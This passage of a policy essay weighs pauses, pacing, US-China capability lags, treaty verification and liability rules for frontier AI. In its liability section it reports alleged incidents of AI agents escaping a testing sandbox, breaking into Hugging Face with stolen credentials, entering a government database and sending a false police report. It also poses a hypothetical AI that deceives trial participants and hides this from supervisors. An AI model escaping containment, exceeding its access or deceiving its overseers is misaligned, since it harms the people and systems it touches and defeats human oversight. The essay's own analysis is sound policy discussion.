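
Amodei has since changed his position considerably. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." On 30 November he announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. The same day, Sam Altman called for "limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people", as Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

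Six weeks at one company won't slow the whole field much. These executives also have commercial reasons for what they say, and Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. Still, if the people who set the pace can decide to change it, it can't be entirely outside human control. Whether rivals would keep to a common halt is a separate and harder problem.

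The third claim follows from the other two only if we also assume that a partial or temporary restriction is worthless. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, criticised the idea that "if stalling AI can't be forever, then it's essentially zero time". Few people reason this way about other dangers. Bacteria will probably evolve resistance to every antibiotic eventually, yet doctors hold back the newest ones because each extra year of a working drug saves lives.

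### The models that exist and the models people fear

Downloaded models don't rule out what many campaigners are asking for. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants a ban on superintelligence, which nobody has built. Ralston (2026), in *Stop!*, asks developers not to create AI that rapidly improves itself, but is happy for today's models to spread and for work on specialised systems such as AlphaFold and self-driving cars to continue.

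METR's measurements give some idea of how far today's models are from future ones. METR estimates the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how many hours they take a skilled person. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, this was about 12 hours. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to METR's data and found that this length doubles about every 5.5 months for closed models, and that open models are 4.4 months behind. The best closed models can therefore handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open models can (2^(4.4/5.5)).

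If the doubling continued for two years after Opus 4.6, closed models would manage tasks about 20 times as long, or roughly six weeks of full-time work. The trend may not last, and longer tasks don't translate directly into danger. But such a model would be much further ahead of today's open models than today's closed models are.

This reply works well for superintelligence but badly for hacking, because anyone can already download models with some of the hacking ability that people feared a year ago. Published models can also improve as users retrain them and connect them to new tools.

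The reply also stops working once somebody builds the capability and others copy it. Mozilla found that the length of tasks that open models can complete has been doubling every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. Advocates should therefore name the specific capability that worries them, rather than "the next generation of models", and check that nobody has built it yet.

### What a delay is worth

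The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, sets out a way to weigh delay in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He assumes that safe superintelligence would end ordinary death and other threats to humanity's survival, which maximizes the harm of waiting. About 0.75 percent of people die each year. He puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as an engineered pandemic, at about 0.1 percent.

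Suppose superintelligence built today had a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, and a year of safety research would cut that to 18 percent. (These two numbers are invented.) Waiting a year would then be worthwhile for people alive now, because the two-point drop in risk would outweigh the loss of about 0.85 points from the delay. If the research cut the risk by only half a point, waiting would leave people alive now worse off, but it would still be worthwhile to somebody who cares mainly about future generations, for whom the main loss is the 0.1 points. If nobody used the year for research, waiting would be a loss for everyone.

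The philosopher Nick Bostrom has used similar reasoning to argue against long delays. By Carlsmith's account, Bostrom finds that people alive today would gain from a delay of a few years at most, even if the initial risk were 99 percent, because the gain from waiting depends on how fast the risk falls. Carlsmith gives future generations more weight and so accepts longer delays. But he doubts that restraint could last for decades, because too many actors could develop AI, governments change, and limits on algorithmic research are hard to verify.

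So both support some delay but disagree about how long it should be. Neither would support a delay with no plan for using it. Anthropic says it will use its six weeks mainly to protect its model weights better and to improve the new model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as its developers intend. Campaigners who ask for a year should be equally specific about how that time would be used.

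### Technologies that people have held back

Grace lists about ten fields in which she thinks concerns about safety or ethics drastically slowed research or use. There should be few such cases if technology always spread as soon as it became possible. Some are much better precedents for AI than others.

| Technology | What held it back | Did people want it? |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines against strep A bacteria | An American ban on human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s | Yes. Strep A was killing 500,000 people a year |
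| Nuclear power | Safety rules and public opposition in many countries | Yes, and some countries kept building |
| Joining DNA from different species | A moratorium by the scientists themselves, followed by guidelines | Yes, and most of the work soon resumed |
| Inheritable gene editing in humans | National laws and stigma, with no global treaty | Not many people so far |
| Biological weapons | A treaty without inspectors | Some governments did |

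Critics of such lists reply that AI is far more profitable, which is a fair objection to the gene editing example. According to Karpf, Anthropic was telling investors about a $30 trillion market, and nobody expects a market close to that size for gene-edited babies. Vaccines and nuclear power are better examples because both were obviously valuable. But they show what governments can do to industries at home, not that a rival country will follow.

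Grace also argues that economic forces are weaker than people think. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. This was a fair point in December 2022, when ChatGPT was three weeks old, but it is much weaker now that nobody is neglecting AI. Karpf has a better answer to the argument from profit. He agrees that new technologies develop where there is money to be made, but regulation affects which uses make money, so a profitable technology can still develop differently under different laws.

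Restraint can work even without a scarce material to control, as gene editing in human embryos shows. The chemicals are cheap and many fertility clinics could learn the technique, yet countries have mostly refrained without any formal agreement. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. Weak demand probably explains much of this restraint. Parents who want to avoid passing on a disease can usually screen embryos instead, but a company that gives up a frontier model has no equally good substitute.

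Biological weapons are the most worrying precedent. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1970s and then secretly expanded its own programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992. Grace herself wonders whether countries gave up such weapons partly because they weren't very useful, but the Soviet government evidently considered them useful.

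The convention had no inspectors, and a weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine plant. A large training run can also look like ordinary data-centre work, so an AI treaty that relied on promises could fail in the same way. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks slowing AI could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

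The cases show that people sometimes hold back a valuable technology, but they give much less reason to expect that rival powers will hold back one that both badly want. The moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments is probably the most useful model for a campaign, because it was short and the scientists used the time to write safety rules.

### What people said about the bomb in 1945 and 1946

People made much the same objection about nuclear weapons. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that no country could keep a monopoly on the atomic bomb. Four months later, a board of consultants to the State Department explained why in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

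According to the Acheson-Lilienthal report, competent scientists everywhere already knew the basic physics. The same industry that could build a bomb also raised living standards, and other countries had an "overwhelming" incentive to develop atomic energy. The consultants expected the American position to change profoundly within five to twenty years, and they thought attempts to suppress the search for knowledge were doomed.

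But Barnard and colleagues did not conclude that control was pointless. They looked for something a bomb-maker could not do without, and found uranium. They added thorium, which can be turned into an explosive once a country has enough uranium to start the process. One high official had reportedly predicted that people would soon extract atomic energy from clay. The group agreed that control would be "vastly more difficult" if this were true, but saw no evidence for it.

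The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority to own the world's uranium, the plants that processed it and any stockpiles. The US Department of Energy credits Oppenheimer with the idea of controlling the mines. A government that wanted a bomb would have to seize a plant, and the report predicted that this would give other countries a clear warning. It rejected a system based on inspection alone, citing an estimate that a single enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors and predicting that inspectors would be slow to recognise new technology.

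The Soviet Union rejected a revised version of the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949, even sooner than the consultants had expected. The pessimists were right about the science and the monopoly, but giving up on control would have been a mistake, because the later agreements that slowed the bomb's spread focused on the same materials.

An opponent can fairly reply that AI is closer to clay. That is true of published models, but training new frontier models still depends on chips. The consultants wanted arrangements that had a reasonable prospect of working for "the next decade or two" and could then adapt, rather than a permanent solution. Chips may not remain a chokepoint for that long, but the same reasoning supports using them while they do.

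### What an advocate can concede

An advocate can grant that published models will remain available permanently, that others will probably copy new capabilities within months, and that no restriction will last forever, without conceding that companies must build whatever comes next.

If somebody at a public meeting says, "Anyone can download Kimi K3. You can't put that back in the bottle," the advocate might answer, "I agree, and I'm not asking anybody to try. An AI that can improve itself without us doesn't exist, so nobody has downloaded one. I'm asking companies not to train one until independent testers have good evidence that we could control it."

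The opponent will probably say that China would build it anyway. The advocate can reply, "China might, but it would need a huge number of chips, and its companies learn a lot from our models. If we go first, we also make it easier for everyone else."

"And if that only buys us four months?"

"Then I'd like to know what the government plans to do with them."

This exchange would not work for an advocate who worries mainly about the hacking that open models can already do. That advocate should concede that the capability has spread and ask for faster fixes for vulnerable software.

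## Judging whether a pause still works when others are months behind

A pause is an agreed or imposed halt to training more capable AI models, while pacing means slowing that work without halting it. Opponents say the spread of AI capabilities defeats both. If the best Chinese models are four months behind the best American ones and only American companies stop, Chinese companies catch up after four months and then take the lead. The world gets the more dangerous models anyway, from developers the pause doesn't bind. Leavy (2026) adds in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that China already leads in open-weight models, and that rules on releasing models would make it harder for American ones to compete.

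Others reply that followers get much of their capability from the frontier, so a halt there would slow them too. *America First*, an essay on Substack, notes that some of the people who fear China would overtake a slower United States also say Chinese companies progress by copying American models. If the copying matters as much as they say, American companies could slow the whole field without a treaty. The essay calls this speculation.

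### What a follower would lose

The lag between American and Chinese models is measured while everyone is racing as fast as they can. In a December 2026 LessWrong post, *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer argued that the important question is what the gap would be if American companies slowed down.

They divide Chinese capability into two parts. The homegrown part comes from China's own chips, researchers and data. The US-derived part has several sources, and a halt in America would affect each source differently.

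| US-derived source | Likely effect of an American halt |
|---|---|
| Distillation | Continues until the copier has nothing better to copy |
| Smuggled chips | None |
| Practice tasks bought for training | Little |
| Espionage, and staff who return to China | Continues, with fewer new secrets to take |
| Help from American models with research | Continues with the existing models |

tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that distillation deserves particular attention because it plausibly contributes a lot to Chinese companies' progress and is relatively fixable. If American companies paused, a Chinese company four months behind could still learn from their better models until it caught up. A pause alone might therefore do little to stop Chinese companies from catching up, and more to slow them once they were ahead. To slow the catching up as well, American companies would have to block distillation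 or keep their best models private.

Nobody knows how big the two parts are. *America First* suggests measuring what share of each new Chinese model's ability comes from public American models, which would be worth knowing before anyone bases a national policy on it.

### How long a lead lasts

Suppose the leader is L months ahead when it pauses, and the follower then advances at a fraction r of the frontier's former speed. Each month the follower makes r months' worth of progress while the leader makes none, so the follower catches up after L/r months.

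| Lead (L) | r = 1 | r = 1/2 | r = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 months | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 7 months | 7 | 14 | 28 |
| 14 months | 14 | 28 | 56 |

Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The lag may be growing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts it at up to nine months as chip controls and the crackdown on distillation take effect.

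There is only indirect evidence for r. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. A Chinese company working without American help would then have an r of about 0.53. At that speed, a four-month lead would last 7.5 months and a seven-month lead would last 13 months. r would be higher while the Chinese company still had American work to copy.

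The same reasoning applies to slowing down rather than halting. Suppose half the follower's speed depends on the leader's progress, so the follower moves at full speed when the leader does and at half speed when the leader stops. If the leader has a four-month lead and halts, the lead lasts eight months. If the leader slows to half speed instead, the follower slows to three-quarters. The gap then closes by a quarter of a month each month and lasts 16 months, during which the leader makes eight months of normal progress. Either way, the leader has put off eight months of progress by the time the follower catches up. On these assumptions, a halt causes no more delay than a slowdown, so its advantage is that outsiders can check it more easily.

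### What the sum leaves out

Companies have models for months before they release them, so the leader's real lead is longer than public release dates suggest. The extra lead helps only if the models stay private. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can distil the models or steal their weights, and doubts that American companies are on track to protect themselves against a hostile state. Companies could use a slowdown to improve their security.

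Research on methods can continue while large training runs stop. If methods become six times as efficient in a year, the first run after a year's halt can achieve what would previously have taken six times the compute. Developers can also accumulate chips during a halt. The world's stock roughly doubled in 2026, and a developer with twice the chips and methods six times as efficient would restart with the equivalent of 12 times its old compute. It could then make up much of the lost progress quickly, so a halt on training alone delays dangerous capabilities by less than the length of the halt.

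Most of these chips would be American, however, and Parrack sees this as the main reason the United States can risk slowing down. He estimates that the United States has nine times China's compute. If China spent half its compute on research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left for running models. It could lose a lead of a few months and still have far more AI at work in its economy and army. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* treats a tenfold compute advantage as worth one to two years. Parrack also considers how this could go wrong. For example, export controls might fail, or China might pool its companies' chips when the United States can't.

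AI that speeds up AI research is the hardest factor to allow for, because the amount of progress made in a month would no longer be fixed. A follower whose models began to do most of its research could move faster than the frontier ever had, which would put r above 1. It's unclear how close this is. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, notes that Anthropic's tests suggest a steeper trend since its Mythos models, but that Epoch AI's tests showed no recent speed-up as of August. If this acceleration is coming, a pause would be much more effective if it started beforehand.

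### One company slows down

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay the main training run of its next model from November to January while continuing its other research. Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that this pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

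Anthropic also committed to waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Forecasters expect more from this measure because the wait recurs with every new model and interrupts the use of AI to improve AI. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, looked at the effect on superintelligence, while Lifland looked at two earlier milestones.

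| Waiting period | AI fully automates AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | About 2 months later (60 to 90 days' wait) | 3.5 to 5 months later (60 to 90 days' wait) | 126 days later |

These numbers all come from the AI Futures Project's model, so one mistaken assumption could make every column wrong, even though the numbers look consistent. They also depend on companies keeping up the waiting period throughout the acceleration. The effect is modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

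Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Amodei's proposed slowdown far too small. He compares it to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Investors don't seem to have minded the proposal. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news.

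For a single company, the relevant followers are its American rivals, which have plenty of chips and may be only weeks behind. The delay is more valuable as a rehearsal, which is partly how Lifland sees the waiting period. A campaign can cite the delay as evidence that a company can slow down and survive, but shouldn't ask for more such delays in the hope of gaining much time.

### One country slows down

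In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. He argues that an extra year or two spent on alignment could now greatly reduce the risk.

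He set a limit on the second step. As *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises it, democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party. That assumes an r of 1, as defined above, and doesn't fit well with the hope for a year or two.

| Time wanted | Highest r if the lead is 4 months | Highest r if the lead is 7 months |
|---|---|---|
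| 12 months | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 24 months | 0.17 | 0.29 |

With r at about a half and a lead of seven months, an American slowdown might gain a year, but not two. Amodei could get closer to two years by widening the lead or slowing the follower, and he asks for measures that might do both. He backs three bills to tighten controls on chips (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

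The November essay, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines American legislation for the slowdown. The legislation would require risk assessments, independent testing, resident evaluators and the waiting period, and would let the government block a dangerous model's release or even its training. Amodei still rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable".

In the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing down. They don't yet ask anyone to slow down. Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, commented that this works only internationally and that a bad implementation could make things worse.

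The Institute for Progress (IFP) complains that the letter doesn't justify its claims and that "pacing" could mean almost anything. It wants the government to decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research are too risky, and to encourage any company that crosses one of those thresholds to move chips and staff to safety research or new products. This is a sensible way to avoid a slowdown that turns out to be unnecessary. But somebody has to notice that a company has crossed a threshold, and if the lead is only four months, spending a month arguing about whether it has would use up a quarter of the lead.

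American support is also patchier than the letter implies. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei in September, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented. President Trump showed no interest. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) adds that companies haven't agreed on what they would limit, that antitrust law might be an obstacle, and that one major developer's refusal would leave almost as much risk as before.

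Other critics doubt that protecting the lead should come before everything else. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, takes Anthropic's warning seriously but doesn't want it to become a pretext for entrenching American companies or escalating the rivalry with Beijing. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead is in, and how a better model would produce military domination without the factories, energy and minerals to go with it. He also warns that if the American lead became overwhelming, China might think it was running out of time and move against Taiwan. This is a serious objection to widening the lead, but a weaker one to slowing down.

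Lifland objects that learning to build superintelligence safely will take many years, far longer than any lead the United States has. He wants American companies to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that they are serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

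### The United States and China slow down together

A pause by treaty is different because it binds the follower too. According to Astral Codex Ten, most people who call for a pause want this kind. It quotes the campaign group Pause AI as asking for an international treaty that China also signs.

The most detailed draft comes from Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for many years. Their *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* appeared in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would do four things:

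1. ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴;
2. track AI chips, and put every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s under monitoring;
3. check what the chips in those clusters are doing;
4. outlaw research that brings superintelligence closer or makes breaches harder to detect.

At the speeds assumed in the section on chips, 16 H100s would need about three years to reach the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring couldn't do much harm quickly. But the cap is so low that it would have forbidden DeepSeek's R1, which took an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Many ordinary companies would want to train models of that size.

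The cap will also keep working only if the ban on research holds. If methods improved sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP now would fit under the cap in about 2.6 years, and the capabilities of recent frontier models that took less would fit sooner. A ban on ideas would be as hard to enforce as secrecy about the hydrogen bomb was, but the treaty's limits on chips would at least slow the experiments that produce those ideas.

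Cheating would be slow if the monitoring worked. A secret project moving at a twentieth of the frontier's old speed would take 80 months to cover a four-month gap. But a treaty that missed a few large data centres would leave a much smaller safety margin. Scott Singer, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, describes the science of verification as nascent. IFP would start with prize competitions, shared test hardware and one fully verifiable data centre. These are modest demands, and they would be useful even without a treaty.

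Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist. The Future of Life Institute tried to build some in October 2025 with a short public statement, which more than 100,000 people signed. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The statement can show politicians that people want a limit, but others would have to define superintelligence in terms an inspector could use and decide who judges whether scientists agree.

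### Would China agree?

Beijing initially rejected Amodei's plan for an AI slowdown. In September the foreign ministry dismissed his warnings as "fearmongering". The commerce ministry called his essay further proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while asking Washington to deny it chips and openly trying to widen the American lead.

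At least one AI researcher shares the officials' distrust. Zhang (2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match him at his speciality within a year, in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu writes that if he slowed down, other companies would build the same models and end his career anyway. He also doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the most advanced AI with everyone.

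Chinese institutions have nevertheless started to write about the same dangers. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that policymakers were already preparing for some of the risks Anthropic's researchers described. Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) says the government's latest safety framework warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend. In November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further, warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival.

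Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, considers the essay's language the strongest on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. But jacquesthibs (2026) notes in *Trump on superintelligence* that the essay doesn't call for slowing down, and that it may express the journal's view rather than a change of policy. Chinese companies are still pressing ahead. Zhipu, for example, wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

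The US and China have at least begun to talk about AI. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", though China's short account of the meeting adds little detail.

There is decent evidence that Chinese officials worry about losing control of AI, but almost none that they would accept a halt. Their refusal of Amodei's plan in September is weaker evidence against a halt than it seems, because the plan came with tighter chip controls and would have kept China behind. Nobody has offered them a pause that binds both sides equally. Singer thinks Beijing may change its mind as Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models.

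Campaigners face a tradeoff because chip controls let an American slowdown last longer but also make China more suspicious of any agreement. IFP thinks a longer lead would give Washington leverage in negotiations. That might be true if American officials said which controls they would relax in return for which inspections.

### Conditions for a pause that holds

A pause is a time-buying demand, since a capability that developers have put off can still arrive later. It does acceptably on the five questions if it meets these conditions:

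1. It limits something inspectors can count. A cap on large training runs qualifies while those runs need thousands of chips. A ban on research in general doesn't.
2. It binds everyone who could reach the frontier before it ends. One company's pause fails here almost at once. An American pause passes for L/r months, which might be anything from four months to a little over a year.
3. Governments can detect a breach and respond before it succeeds. If the gap is four months and the cheater moves at half the old speed, they have eight months for both.
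4. A breach is still reversible when they find it. They can shut down a data centre or lock up an unpublished model, so developers have to protect their weights and publish none that exceed the limit.
5. The time is long enough for a specific piece of work. Moving weights to more secure servers might take months, which an American slowdown could provide. If Lifland is right that making superintelligence safe will take many years, only an agreement with China could provide enough.

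## Demanding liability for AI harms

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one causes. Unlike a pause, it doesn't have to bind every developer near the frontier. Courts usually act after something has gone wrong, so enforcement doesn't require counting chips or stopping model files from spreading. This suits a campaign that expects AI capabilities to spread, but the demand fails when the defendant can't be identified, is abroad and out of the court's reach, or can't pay.

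### Three rules for deciding who pays

Under negligence, a company pays only if it took less care than the law requires. A developer that ran every test a careful developer would have run owes nothing, even if its model later causes harm. Under strict liability, the company pays whenever it causes the harm, however careful it was.

Under European product liability rules, a victim has to prove that the product was defective, but not that its maker was careless. A kitchen knife isn't defective just because somebody used it in a stabbing. Courts will have to decide whether a model that helps a criminal attack a network is defective, like a car with faulty brakes, or was misused, like the knife.

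The economic case for liability is that developers earn money from AI while outsiders bear much of the risk. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) models a company that spends x on care, which leaves a probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. Society is best off when x + p(x)h is as small as possible. A strictly liable company that can pay in full faces the same sum, so it chooses the right amount of care by minimizing its own costs.

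In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil supports strict liability for AI because courts would struggle to say what reasonable care means in such a technical field. A negligence standard also gives companies a reason to adopt only well-established safety practices, whereas strict liability rewards them for finding better ones.

### When the harm is bigger than the company

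Suppose a model has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing $50 billion in harm. The expected harm is 0.001 × $50 billion, or $50 million a year. But a developer worth $1 billion can't lose more than $1 billion, so its expected liability is only $1 million a year. Lawyers call a company that can't pay for all the harm it causes "judgment-proof".

| Developer's worth | Expected liability per year | Saving if it halves the risk |
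|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $50 million | $25 million |
| $10 billion | $10 million | $5 million |
| $1 billion | $1 million | $500,000 |
| $50 million | $50,000 | $25,000 |

If a precaution halves the risk and costs $3 million a year, society saves $25 million, but only the two larger companies save more than they spend. As a capability gets cheaper, the smaller developers lower in this table acquire it. The spread of AI therefore weakens the incentive to take precautions, even if every developer is easy to sue.

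Shavell finds the problem less severe under negligence, because a company that takes enough care owes nothing. Suppose another precaution halves the risk for $800,000 a year, and courts would consider a developer careless without it. Under strict liability, the $1 billion company would save only $500,000, so it wouldn't take the precaution. Under negligence, it would avoid the whole $1 million in liability, so it would. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan dispute that negligence usually has this advantage (*Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, 2005). If Shavell is right, though, strict liability is a better rule for large developers than for the small ones that will have the same capabilities later.

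### Making developers face the whole risk

A law could require developers to insure against the full $50 billion. A fair premium would be $50 million a year, so even the $1 billion company would have to consider the whole expected cost before releasing its model. If the insurer could check that the company had halved the risk, it would cut the premium by $25 million. If it couldn't check, the premium would stay the same whatever the company did, and a fully insured company might take less care than an uninsured one. Shavell gives the example of an insurer that can't tell how well a nuclear utility trains its operators.

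Insurers have a mixed record as supervisors. Trout (2025) cites some that enforced safety codes and funded safety research, and others that underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged box-ticking (*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, recommends requiring insurance only for catastrophic risks. A few major developers would buy cover from one specialised insurer, ideally one they owned jointly. Each would then help pay for the others' accidents, which would give them a reason to watch one another. But the requirement would not cover anyone else who can train or modify a model.

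Nuclear power is the usual precedent for AI liability. The American Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made nuclear operators buy insurance but capped their liability, leaving the public to bear any larger loss. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar system for AI, in which the developer alone bears strict but limited liability. Weil objects to the cap because, while regulators know how to make a reactor safe, nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. Weil wants developers or their insurers to bear the worst risks too.

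Removing the cap wouldn't create the money, however. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes the government as insurer of last resort but concedes that governments couldn't pay for an existential catastrophe either.

Weil's best-known proposal is meant to collect the money before a catastrophe, by adding punitive damages when a smaller accident could easily have been much worse. For example, an AI system running a drug trial might deceive people into taking part and hide this from its supervisors.

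1. The drug injures 100 people, who each suffer $100,000 of harm. Ordinary compensation comes to $10 million.
2. The jury finds that using this system carried a 0.2 percent risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion.
3. The expected cost of that risk is 0.002 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion.
4. Each victim therefore receives another $20 million.

American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to award 200 times the actual loss. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change this. Estimating the risk would be harder. Weil replies that regulators have to make similar estimates, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. That is true, but a regulator can revise a rule that is off by a factor of ten, while a company ordered to pay ten times too much in damages may go bankrupt before it can appeal. The $1 billion company couldn't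 pay the $2 billion, so the proposal works mainly on large developers.

This approach also depends on small accidents coming before big ones. In comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that companies might learn to prevent small accidents without doing much to prevent a catastrophe. The answer offered there is to set the highest damages for accidents whose prevention would also reduce the larger risk. That is sensible, but the jury would have to estimate yet another number.

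A simpler fix is to bar developers with too little money. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, points out that this also excludes people whose work is worth more than the harm it risks. A $50 billion minimum would shut universities and start-ups out of frontier AI, and the few giant companies that remained would have no more reason to be careful than before.

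Finally, the law can extend liability to other businesses in the supply chain. This helps if they have money and some control over the risk. A company that rents out a model, for example, can monitor its customers but can't do much about what the model learned in training. Extending liability conflicts with Trout's idea of making the developer solely liable, which would leave victims with nobody to sue if the developer had disappeared.

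### The Hugging Face break-in

The most important test of liability for frontier AI so far concerns models that OpenAI had not released. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

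California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days. The state alleges that OpenAI left safeguards off its experimental models, missed signs in earlier weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. It also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

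California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", which matters because courts often ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the harm. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that this requirement fits AI agents badly, since neither a developer nor a user can predict the exact steps an agent will take. California relies on a more general kind of foresight, arguing that OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it knew to be flawed. That seems fair when the company designed both the models and the test. The argument would be harder to make if a customer had given the agents a careless instruction, because the court would then have to divide the fault.

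The state wants civil penalties, OpenAI's profits from the risky practices, and a court order to change those practices. It isn't asking for compensation for Hugging Face. It can ask for the order because it is suing under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which let a court stop dangerous conduct. The order could prevent a worse accident, so the suit is a partial exception to the rule that liability comes too late.

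Campaigners can sue too. Four days earlier, Public Citizen and three other organisations filed a case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites other alleged incidents, including agents entering an Australian government health database and sending a false report to the Philadelphia police.

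People can't sue over an incident they don't know about. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* notes that California's frontier AI law didn't require OpenAI to report the break-in. A campaign for liability should therefore also demand mandatory incident reporting.

It is too early to say whether lawsuits make developers more careful. OpenAI said in August that it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). By then a group of states had written to the company, but California had not sued. OpenAI was also preparing to go public, so it may have been as worried about investors as about prosecutors.

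### What European law covers

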